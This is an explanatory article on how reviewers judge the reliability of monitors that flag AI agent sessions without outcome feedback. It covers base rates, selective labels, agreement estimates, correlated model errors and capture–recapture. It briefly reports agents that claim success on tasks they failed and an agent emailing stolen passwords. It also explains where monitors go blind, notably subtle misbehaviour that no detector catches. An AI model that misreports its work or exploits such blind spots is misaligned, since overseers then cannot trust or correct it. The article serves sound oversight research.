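# How operators judge the reliability of AI monitors when outcomes are not reported back

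## Monitors, alarms and what it means to know their reliability

A monitor is an automatic system that watches a process and raises an alert when it detects signs of a problem. Smoke detectors, power station alarm panels and software that screens card payments for fraud are all monitors. A newer kind watches other AI systems. An AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop, reads files and web pages, and acts through software tools) can work unsupervised for hours, so developers use a second program to read the record of each session and flag anything that looks dangerous. Some of these monitors also intervene. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes one that blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

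An operator decides what to do when a monitor raises alerts and when it raises none. An operator whose monitor watches AI systems is a reviewer. A reviewer typically works through a queue of flagged sessions, opening one, reading what the agent did, deciding that it was only doing what its user had asked, and closing the alert before moving to the next. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview says that around 50 agent sessions a week are reviewed manually, and that the monitors flag about 1% of the traffic from which those sessions are drawn. Often nobody tells the reviewer whether a closed alert was harmless, or what happened in the sessions the monitor didn't flag. The reviewer still needs some view of how good the monitor is, because that view determines how closely they read the next alert and how comfortable they feel when there is none.

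### One monitor, several numbers

A monitor's alert is a hit if there is a real problem and a false alarm if there isn't. Its silence is a miss if there is a real problem and a correct silence if there isn't. Correct silences are by far the most common of these four outcomes and the least noticed.

A monitor's hit rate is the share of real problems that it flags (machine-learning papers call this "recall" or "true positive rate"), and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases in which something really is wrong, so it describes the traffic rather than the monitor.

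None of these is quite what an operator needs with an alert on the screen. The operator doesn't yet know whether the case is harmful, so the useful question runs the other way: given an alert, how likely is a real problem? That is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Its twin, the negative predictive value, is the share of unflagged cases that really are harmless. As Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain, both follow by Bayes' theorem from the other three. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

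positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

negative predictive value = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*)

Suppose that agents run 100,000 sessions, 10 of which are harmful, and that the monitor has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | about 500 | about 508 |
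| Silence | 2 | about 99,490 | about 99,492 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Of some 508 alerts, 8 are real, a positive predictive value of about 1.6%. The developer can correctly call the monitor 80% reliable, even though the reviewer is also correct that 98% of its alerts are wrong.

The monitor is still useful. The chance that a given session is harmful is 1 in 10,000 before the monitor's result is known, more than 1 in 70 after an alert, and about 1 in 50,000 if there is no alert. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases the monitor gets right, does not show this. This monitor is right in 99.5% of sessions, while one that never raised an alert would be right in 99.99%.

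The low share of correct alerts in this example is due mostly to the base rate. On a test set in which half the sessions are harmful, 99.4% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. Test sets tend to have about that share of harmful cases, or at least far more than ordinary traffic, because their makers need enough of them to measure detection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) notes that misuse is much rarer in the world than in its own benchmark of some 6,200 agent transcripts. It therefore avoids the F1 score, a popular average of hit rate and positive predictive value that changes with the share of harmful cases, and reports the hit rate a monitor reaches while its false alarm rate stays under 10%. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but operating one at a 10% false alarm rate would give the reviewer in the example roughly 10,000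 false alarms.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of misbehaving agents, does this calculation for two monitors at its own base rate of 8.1%. The first, a language model acting as judge, catches 95.4% of the bad cases and flags 5.6% of the harmless ones, so 60% of its alerts are true. The second, which matches fixed patterns, catches 86% of the bad cases but flags 78% of the harmless ones, so only 9% of its alerts are true. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, which seems doubtful for a developer's everyday traffic. If 8% of Anthropic's internal traffic were harmful, monitors that flag about 1% of it would have to be missing about seven in eight harmful cases. At the worked example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 590 of the language model's alerts would be true.

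Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from current agent monitors were for safe sessions. The same caution applies to these figures because they are benchmark results, and the share of false alarms from these monitors would be higher on traffic where harm is rarer.

A monitor's hit rate can mislead unless it is reported with the false alarm rate. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) had language models decide whether something an agent had done warranted telling the user, using 50 samples that did and 50 that did not from each of several benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna, working from the raw records, flagged 90% of the samples that warranted disclosure and 88% of those that didn't. Flagging 90% of all samples at random would have done about as well.

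Most monitors produce a score and raise an alert when it crosses a threshold, so lowering the threshold produces both more hits and more false alarms. Pramod and colleagues use suspicion scores from 1 to 10 and treat the threshold as something to tune to the number of false alarms that human reviewers have time for. A monitor's reliability, as reviewers experience it, therefore depends partly on staffing. A stricter threshold doesn't always separate true alarms from false ones. In the 510 alarms that Yan and colleagues examined, the two were mixed together across the whole range of scores.

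A monitor's flag rate also depends on what counts as one case. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the individual calls an agent makes. The threshold was nominally set to flag 5% of calls, and 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. However, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag, so halting an episode at any flag would be much more disruptive than the 5% rate suggests.

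Timing also complicates the definition of a hit. In one transcript that Pramod and colleagues describe, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and emails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. Flagging the session at message 71 would usually count as a hit, even though the attacker already has the passwords.

### Trust, reliance and the match with performance

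An operator's response to a monitor involves both trust and reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the person's decisions follow the machine. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

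Circumstances often keep operators from relying on a monitor as much or as little as they trust it. Lee and See mention workload, the operator's confidence in their own ability, lack of time, and the effort of using the system. A reviewer who thinks the monitor is poor may still escalate every alert because the procedure requires it, and one who thinks highly of it may skip half the queue when time is short. So researchers can't determine what people believe just by measuring what they do, or what people will do just by giving them a questionnaire about trust.

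Reliance on a monitor takes two forms. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance on silence is taking no precautions because there has been no alert. In an analysis that Wiczorek and colleagues adopt from Meyer, compliance ought to depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance on silence only on the negative predictive value. In the laboratory, different errors do affect the two, but the separation is less clear. In the worked example, the two predictive values are 1.6% and 99.998%, so a reviewer could reasonably doubt nearly every alert and hardly ever worry about silence. How to respond to an alert also depends on the consequences of each response. At 1.6%, ten minutes of reading may be worthwhile, but shutting down a customer's agent immediately probably isn't.

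Measuring either form takes care, since an operator who does what the monitor suggests might have done it anyway. Wiczorek and colleagues compare people's readiness to report a problem with and without the monitor's cue, and count only the difference. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address the same problem by defining a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the AI's recommendation when their own decision would have been different. They then compare that level with how often a perfectly rational person with the same information would follow the AI. Following it more often than that is over-reliance, and less often is under-reliance.

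This replaces a common definition on which good reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That standard judges people by facts they didn't have. It also fails to distinguish holding a wrong belief about how often the AI is right from choosing badly given a correct belief, which Guo and colleagues treat separately. The first problem calls for better information about the AI, and the second may call for better incentives or a clearer display. Their framework assumes that the person has formed their own opinion on each case. A reviewer has no opinion about the 99,492 sessions that never reached the queue, so their definition hardly applies to those sessions.

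Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. The behavioural counterpart, calibrated reliance, is following the monitor as much as its real performance warrants. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how far trust moves when capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A reviewer might have a fair idea of a monitor's overall quality without knowing that it detects stolen passwords well but slow sabotage very poorly.

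The terms misuse and disuse come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is relying too much on a system. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Disuse is neglecting a system that would have helped. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate. Their diagnosis comes from aircraft and industrial plants, but it fits the worked example closely. A reviewer who has heard "80% reliable" and expects four alerts in five to be real starts out trusting the monitor too much. After a few dozen false alarms in a row, the same reviewer may stop reading alerts properly and dismiss the 8 real ones along with the other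 500.

Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, note that people commonly assume machines are perfect until they have seen them perform or have other data on what they can do. They are writing about robots and decision aids in workplaces generally. Reviewers who aren't told outcomes can't easily see how well a monitor performs, so they may have little chance to correct that assumption.

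### What the operator gets to hear

The richest form of information is outcome feedback, in which the operator learns the truth after each case. Experiments can provide it because the experimenter knows the answers, but few real control rooms do. In an experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students looked for a target digit in blurred images with the help of red and green cues, and after each of 280 trials the screen showed whether the student's answer had been correct.

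Summary feedback gives the operator the monitor's overall accuracy on a set of cases, without results for each case. Guo and colleagues mention one version, reporting the AI's accuracy on held-out test data, as a possible remedy for wrong beliefs. How much this helps a reviewer depends on which figures they get. The reviewer in the example would learn almost nothing from being told that the monitor is "99.5% accurate", although that would be true. A hit rate and a false alarm rate would be more useful, provided the reviewer also had some idea of the base rate.

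Most reviewers who get any feedback get selective feedback, meaning that they learn the truth only for some cases, typically those that the monitor flagged and somebody investigated. The investigator cross-checks the alert by looking at the underlying data to see whether it is right. Suppose the reviewer in the example cross-checks all 508 alerts and never errs. The log then contains 8 real problems and 500 false alarms. The reviewer can calculate the positive predictive value exactly and, because almost all sessions are harmless, can also estimate the false alarm rate well.

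The reviewer cannot work out the hit rate from the alert log. That would require the total number of harmful sessions, including the ones the monitor missed, which raised no alert. The hit rate is 80% if the monitor missed 2 harmful sessions and 10% if it missed 72. In both cases the log contains the same 508 alerts, of which 8 were real, so checking them more carefully would not help. Misses are found only when someone reviews sessions that raised no alert, or when the harm is discovered some other way.

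The selection also works in the other direction. Yan and colleagues wanted to train a program to pick out likely false alarms. The sessions already known to be safe, a natural source of training examples, were ones the monitor had let through, whereas the false alarms were safe sessions it had stopped. The two groups may look quite different, so a program that learns from the first risks copying the monitor's errors.

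Cross-checks are also less certain than they sound. When a smoke detector goes off, someone can look for the fire, but a reviewer who reads an agent's transcript can only form an opinion about what the agent was doing. If the reviewer closes a harmful session because it looked innocent, the log records the alarm as false.

Feedback can also arrive too late to be of much use in judging the current monitor. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for tests in which its models had unexpectedly had internet access and caused security incidents. The first review missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for the evaluation group METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by its own model, Claude, which found the same four incidents.

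Many operators get no feedback. They see the alerts and how many there are, and they may notice whether the monitor's output matches their own impression of a case or the output of a second monitor.

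## What can be inferred about a monitor without knowing the truth

An operator who gets no feedback can still compare the monitor's verdicts with their own. The comparison can be quite informative, but only if the operator and monitor make different mistakes and real problems are reasonably common.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Suppose an operator judges each case before seeing the monitor's verdict. The operator is right in a share *a* of cases and the monitor in a share *b*, and each does equally well on harmful and harmless cases. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so that the monitor is no more likely to be wrong when the operator is. With only two possible verdicts, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

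agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use agreement rates to work out how people might judge advisers when nobody tells them the right answers. Take an operator who is right 70% of the time and a monitor that is right 90% of the time. They are both right in 63% of cases and both wrong in 3%, so they agree in 66%. An operator who took the agreement rate for the monitor's accuracy would put it at 66%, slightly below their own 70%. As Pescetelli and Yeung point out, an imperfect judge who reasons this way underrates every competent adviser. But the operator could still rank monitors correctly, because they would agree with a 60% accurate monitor in only 54% of cases.

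Operators who know their own accuracy can correct for it by solving the formula for *b*:

*b* = (agreement − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1)

With the operator's accuracy *a* at 0.70 and agreement at 0.66, this gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.90, the monitor's true accuracy. But operators who get no feedback on the monitor usually get none on their own judgments either. One who is right 70% of the time but believes it is 90% will calculate (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80 and underrate the monitor at 0.70. One who assumes 60% will get 1.30, which is at least obviously impossible. The division also magnifies chance variation, so at *a* = 0.70 a 4-point error in the measured agreement rate shifts the estimate by 10 points. An operator who is guessing learns nothing, because at *a* = 0.50 every monitor agrees with them half the time.

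The same agreement rate could also come from a 90% accurate operator and a 70% accurate monitor, or from two judges who are each right about 78% of the time. If errors are independent, adding a third judge makes it possible to calculate each judge's accuracy from agreement rates without knowing the correct answers. A judge's edge over guessing is twice their accuracy minus one, so 70% accuracy is an edge of 0.4. Doubling a pair's agreement rate and subtracting one gives the product of their edges. Suppose a second monitor is 80% accurate. The operator agrees with the original monitor in 66% of cases and with the new one in 62%, and the monitors agree with each other in 74%, so the products are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.48. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.16, the square of the operator's edge. The operator's edge is therefore 0.4, which means 70% accuracy.

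*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that estimates from methods of this general kind converge to the true accuracies as cases accumulate, provided the errors are independent. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints, such as that one item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. Its estimates were within a few percent of the truth on four real datasets.

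### When operator and monitor make the same mistakes

Suppose the operator and the monitor are each right 70% of the time and are wrong on exactly the same cases. They always agree, so the monitor looks perfect to the operator. An operator who knew their own accuracy would have reason to be suspicious. If errors are independent, even a perfect monitor agrees with the operator only when the operator is right, so agreement can't exceed 70% except by luck. A higher rate means either that the two share errors or that the operator is more accurate than they thought.

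People and monitors are likely to share errors when they judge from the same misleading evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI agents that report success on tasks they have failed. Language models acting as judges tended to rate a run as more complete if the agent said it had succeeded, whether or not it had. A human reviewer reading the same closing message could easily make the same mistake, although the paper compared models rather than people.

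A second AI monitor is also a weak independent check, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, because shared wrong answers counted as right. It underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that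 models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic grader and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. None of this work tests monitors reading agent transcripts in ordinary use, so the size of the effect there is uncertain, but its direction seems fairly clear. A developer who checks one model's alerts with another should expect the two to agree more often than their accuracy justifies.

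When an operator and a monitor disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. If they disagree on 34 of 100 cases, they have made at least 34 errors between them, so one of them has made at least 17, and they can't both be more than 83% accurate. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a general method on the fact that disagreement rules out some combinations of accuracy, while complete agreement rules out none.

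In his simplest example, a single judge sorts 10 items into two categories, putting 4 in one and 6 in the other. A score sheet records how many items truly belong to each category and how many of each the judge got right. Before the totals are known, 286 score sheets are possible. The totals reduce these to 35, since anywhere from 0 to 4 items in the first group and from 0 to 6 in the second could be correct. The 35 include both a perfect score and a score of zero.

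*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the same reasoning to two or more judges to produce a "no-knowledge alarm". The alarm goes off only when at least one judge must have fallen below a chosen standard, so it never raises a false alarm, but it can miss a great deal. On 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, judged by GPT-4 and by the people who built the benchmark, the method could prove only that one judge was below about 46% accuracy on one kind of verdict, although GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties was about 14%. The alarm also doesn't identify which judge is at fault.

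### Confident judgments and rare problems

Operators can get more out of agreement by attending to how sure they were. Suppose that their confidence is well founded, so that they are right in 95% of the cases where they feel 95% sure. The agreement formula then applies separately at each level of confidence:

| Operator's confidence | Agreement with a 90% accurate monitor | Agreement with a 60% accurate monitor |
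|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 55% | 54% | 51% |

The good monitor is 27 points ahead of the poor one among the confident cases, but only 3 points ahead among the near-guesses. An operator would need roughly a hundred times as many cases to detect the smaller gap.

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people learn about advisers by weighting agreement and disagreement by their own confidence, and their experiments offer some support. If you are 80% sure and your adviser disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the adviser is right, so you lower your opinion of them, but by less than if you had been certain. This also lets you discover that an adviser is better than you are. Counting agreements alone can't show this, because even a perfect adviser agrees with you only as often as you are right. You are right more often when you are confident, so a very good adviser agrees with you in nearly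 all of those cases.

The weak point is the assumption that operators are right when they feel sure. If a reviewer is confidently wrong about some type of attack, a monitor that flags it correctly loses the most credit, and a monitor that makes the same mistake as the reviewer gains the most.

The agreement rule fails when problems are rare, even if the operator is competent. In the earlier example, 10 of 100,000 sessions are harmful and the working monitor raises 508 alerts. An operator who finds nothing wrong in any session would agree with that monitor in about 99.5% of sessions, but would agree 100% of the time with a monitor that has crashed and raises no alerts. The rule would therefore rate the crashed monitor higher. A more skilled operator would hardly change this, because the 10 harmful sessions can shift the agreement rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Weighting by confidence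 doesn't help either, since the sessions an operator is surest about are nearly all harmless.

The formula fails here because it gives each judge a single accuracy, whereas a monitor has two rates, one for hits and one for false alarms. Two monitors that watch the same traffic produce four counts: sessions that both flag, sessions that only the first flags, sessions that only the second flags, and sessions that neither flags. These counts add up to a known total, so only three of them are independent. That is too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the two hit rates, the two false alarm rates and the base rate.

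*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) explains that medical statisticians faced the same problem with diagnostic tests when no definitive test existed. The problem can be solved by using prior information about some of the unknowns or by adding a second unlabelled dataset. The Hui–Walter method from epidemiology adds a second population with a different base rate. Together, the two populations supply six facts for six unknowns, because the second population adds only one unknown, its base rate. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies this method to continuous streams of data.

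A developer could try this by running two monitors on both internal and customer traffic. It would have to assume that each monitor has the same hit rate and false alarm rate on both, and that the two monitors don't tend to miss the same harmful sessions or flag the same harmless ones. The first assumption is doubtful, since internal misbehaviour and customer misuse may look quite different. The estimates would also be very unstable if either stream contained only a few harmful sessions.

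### What checked alerts leave undetermined

Reviewers who investigate every alert still can't work out the hit rate, because the alerts let them estimate only the product of the base rate and the hit rate. Eight true alerts could come from 10 harmful sessions and a hit rate of 80%, or from 20 harmful sessions and a hit rate of 40%. The same ambiguity affects trends. If true alerts rise from 8 one month to 16 the next, the monitor may have become twice as good at catching misbehaviour, or the agents may be misbehaving twice as often.

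Hit and false alarm rates calculated from the checked cases alone are badly wrong. In the worked example, nobody checked the sessions that raised no alert, so the monitor had flagged every session in the log with a known outcome, 8 harmful and 500 harmless. Both rates therefore appeared to be 100%, when the true hit rate was 80% and the true false alarm rate was 0.5%.

Medicine calls this problem verification bias, and machine learning calls it selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical term to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests whose results decide which patients get a definitive examination. The machine-learning term comes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues on outcomes that become visible only after certain human decisions. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018),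 developers who train on such outcomes want a model that predicts whether something will happen, but get one that predicts whether it will happen to people for whom a human already expected it.

### How people fill in the outcomes they don't see

Because some outcomes are missing from the log, an operator's belief about the hit rate must come partly from assumptions. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe their 1978 model of how people stay confident in judgment that has little or no value. An employer sees how hires turn out but never sees how rejected applicants would have done. If most applicants are capable, most hires will do well even if the employer picked them at random, and the employer will feel like a good judge of character. *Why Don't They Learn*, a commentary on hiring, suggests that managers probably also count each rejection as a correct decision.

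An alert queue meets the conditions that Einhorn and Hogarth describe. A reviewer who closed all 508 alerts in the worked example without reading them would be right 98% of the time. They would almost never hear a complaint and might reasonably conclude that they were good at spotting false alarms.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. The good service brings good tips, which confirm his theory. He could test it by giving some promising customers poor service and some unpromising ones good service, but that would cost him money if his theory was right. Monitors that block actions create a similar problem. No harm follows a blocked action, whether it was dangerous or not, so every block can look like a success. To find out which blocks were necessary, the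 developer would have to let some suspect actions run, presumably in a sealed copy of the system. To look for dangerous actions the monitor missed, it would have to pay reviewers to read sessions that are almost all harmless.

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, tested how people cope with selective feedback. Participants reconstructed their experience from their general knowledge of the task, in effect filling in unseen outcomes with what they expected, rather than simply remembering the outcomes they had seen. Contrary to a common worry in the field, the selective and biased feedback did not impair their decisions.

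That result is reassuring for many kinds of decision, but less so for judging a monitor, because people can infer individual outcomes almost perfectly and still have no idea what share of problems the monitor misses. A reviewer who assumes that every silent session was harmless will be right about 99,490 times out of 99,492. But the reviewer will also count both misses as correct silences, leaving a tally of 8 hits and no misses, an apparent hit rate of 100%. Any monitor that caught at least one real problem would appear to have the same rate.

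### A decision-maker who may never find out

Operators might instead ignore the cases they can't verify. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse a decision-maker who does this, such as a doctor who decides whether to order biopsies with advice from a machine that may be better or worse than the doctor. The doctor and the machine each assess the patient. The doctor combines the two assessments, giving the machine's more weight the more the doctor trusts it, and orders a biopsy if disease seems likely enough. Only a biopsy reveals whether the patient has the disease, so the doctor's belief about the machine changes only after a biopsy.

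To see how this goes wrong, suppose that a better machine has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and that a worse one has 60% and 30%. The doctor knows these figures but not which machine they have. Each confirmed hit multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each false alarm divides them by 3.

Suppose the machine is the better one, 10 patients in 100 are ill, and the doctor currently follows its advice. On average, the machine will produce 9 hits and 9 false alarms, which together lower the odds that it is the better one by a factor of about 500. It will also correctly raise no alarm for 81 healthy patients. These cases are the best evidence for the machine, but the doctor orders no biopsies for those patients and so doesn't count them in its favour.

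As the doctor loses faith in the machine, they go back to relying on their own judgment and order biopsies that the machine advises against. Many of these show that the machine was right, so the doctor's confidence recovers and they start following it again. The false alarms then lower their confidence once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the share of cases needing action is at or below a threshold, about 23% with the numbers used here, this cycle continues forever and the doctor never settles on the truth.

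The opposite mistake can occur when cases needing action are common. If 70 patients in 100 are ill and the doctor follows the worse machine, it produces 42 hits and 9 false alarms, along with 28 misses that nobody sees, and the odds that it is the better machine rise more than a thousandfold. Above a second threshold, here about 58% of patients being ill, chance determines whether the doctor becomes permanently convinced that the worse machine is better or reaches the right conclusion.

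ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, presents the result as an alternative explanation for algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override machines that make better decisions than they do. People may override a good machine because they never see evidence in their work that it is good, rather than because they dislike machines.

A reviewer who investigates every alert and nothing else is closest to a simplified version of the model in which the decision-maker always follows the machine. In that version, when problems are rarer than a certain threshold, belief in a better machine drifts to zero. It doesn't recover, because the decision-maker never checks cases the machine didn't flag. Harmful sessions are so rare in agent monitoring that it falls well below any plausible threshold.

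The model's decision-maker doesn't learn from how often the machine raises alerts. In the example with 10 ill patients, the better machine raises about 18 alerts per 100 patients and the worse one about 33. A doctor who knew the expected rates could tell the machines apart by counting alerts, without any biopsies. Real operators notice how often an alarm goes off, so their beliefs probably don't drift exactly as the model predicts.

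The model's prediction also conflicts with the one that follows from *Constructivist Coding*. Operators who ignore unverified silences should come to distrust good monitors whenever problems are rare, while operators who count silences as successes should come to trust almost any quiet monitor, including one that has crashed. The same person could have both habits, and might doubt the alerts but feel quite safe between them.

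### Estimating the total from two detectors

An operator with two ways of finding problems can estimate how many both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals such as fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and check what share of a later catch is marked. According to *drpop* (2021), which presents software for such estimates, the two-list version goes back to Petersen in 1896.

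Suppose the monitor finds 8 harmful sessions, a separate detector finds 5, and 4 sessions are on both lists. The monitor caught 4 of the other detector's 5, so its hit rate is probably around 80%. If its 8 finds are 80% of the total, there are 10 harmful sessions altogether:

total = (found by the monitor × found by the other detector) / found by both = 8 × 5 / 4 = 10

The two lists contain 9 different sessions, so about one remains undiscovered. With this estimate, an operator could tell whether there were 10 harmful sessions or 20, which the alert log alone would not show. But the estimate is unreliable when few sessions appear on both lists. With 3 sessions in common the total would be about 13, and with 5 it would be 8.

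Like the agreement rule, this method assumes that a harmful session the monitor catches is no more likely to appear on the second list than one it misses. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size*, note that the two lists are not independent in many applications in practice. In the simulations in *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), breaking the assumption produced a significant bias.

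The most likely reason for dependence between monitors is that some problems are much easier to see than others. Suppose there are 200 harmful sessions, 100 blatant and 100 subtle, and two detectors each catch 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each detector finds 100 sessions. Both find about 82 of the same sessions, 81 of them blatant, so the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122, which is 78 too low. The estimated hit rate for each detector is 82%, but the true rate is 50%.

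Monitors with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one looks for stolen passwords and another for sabotage, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be too high. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021), which applies the method to job vacancies, distinguishes this negative dependence, where being on one list makes a case less likely to be on the other, from positive dependence, where it makes that more likely.

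Sorting the cases by type before estimating can help. *drpop* relies on the weaker assumption that the lists are independent among cases that share known characteristics, such as location. In the example, the estimates are 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 blatant sessions and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 subtle ones, which give the correct total of 200. But the estimate for the subtle sessions depends on the only one that both detectors caught, and the operator has to know which sessions count as subtle. If neither detector ever catches a subtle session, the lists look the same as if none existed.

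A useful second detector has to work differently from the monitor, but it need not be better. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the scores from a language-model judge and a much simpler statistical detector were only moderately correlated (0.41). The two caught partly different failures, and a weighted blend of them improved detection. But moderate correlation is enough to bias an estimate based on the overlap between what two detectors catch. A random sample of all sessions, reviewed regardless of the monitor's verdict, is independent of the monitor by design, though when problems are rare the sample has to be very large to contain any.

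## Laboratory experiments with imperfect alarms

Most of what researchers know about how people treat unreliable monitors comes from laboratory experiments in which students run a simulated plant or aircraft fitted with an alarm. Experimenters set how often the alarm is right, so they can compare people's behaviour with its real performance. Some tell participants the alarm's reliability in advance, many reveal whether each decision was correct, and a few leave participants to judge the alarm from what they see. An operator who gets no feedback is in much the same position as this last group. The other designs mainly show how people act on a belief about reliability once they have one.

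### Responding to a share of the alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding hand–eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit psychologists call probability matching. They could have formed that expectation from instructions or from outcomes, and the study's summary does not specify which.

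Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms can earn fewer points than responding to every alarm. Suppose that an operator cannot tell true alarms from false ones, and that a correct decision earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 2, the payoffs that Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. If 75% of alarms are true, an operator who responds to all of them is right 75 times in 100 and earns 100 points. An operator who matches responds to 75 alarms, of which about 56 are true, and ignores 25, of which about 6 are false. This operator makes 62.5 correct decisions on average and earns 50 points. The table shows the expected points per 100 alarms, first with these payoffs and then with a penalty of 20 for ignoring a true alarm.

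| True alarms | Penalty for a miss | Always respond | Never respond | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | −100 | 100 | 50 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 2 | 100 | −100 | 50 |
| 25% | 20 | −100 | −350 | −288 |
| 50% | 20 | 0 | −900 | −450 |
| 75% | 20 | 100 | −1,450 | −288 |

Matching mixes responding and ignoring at random, so it can never beat the better of always responding and always ignoring. With equal penalties, an operator should respond to every alarm if more than half are true and otherwise to none. With the larger penalty for misses, responding to every alarm is best once about 15% are true. In the earlier worked example, where 1.6% of alerts were real, a reviewer who matched would act on 8 of the 508 alerts, effectively chosen at random, and would have about an 88% chance of missing all 8 real problems.

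The other 10% or so of the students followed an all-or-none policy. Schuler (2024), reviewing this work in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reports that they responded to all alarms when 75% were true and ignored them when 25% were, which is the best policy under equal penalties. This policy is more common when people can't check the alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2003 review by Bliss of his own studies, in which all-or-none responders made up 0 to 12% of participants who could check individual alarms, but as many as 52% of those who couldn't.

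### Alarms that operators cannot check

Manzey and colleagues compared these two situations directly in four experiments with a total of 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic inspector showed a red light for containers it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest. They could send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing sums to order supplies. The inspector always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters varied only the base rate of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which gave five groups with positive predictive values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

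While these students practised on 100 containers, a buzzer sounded whenever they made a wrong decision. The experimenters then asked them to estimate the alarm's hits and errors, and showed them the true figures. The buzzer was off during the test, so the experiments show how people act without case-by-case feedback when they already know how good the alarm is. This is a much easier position than a reviewer's.

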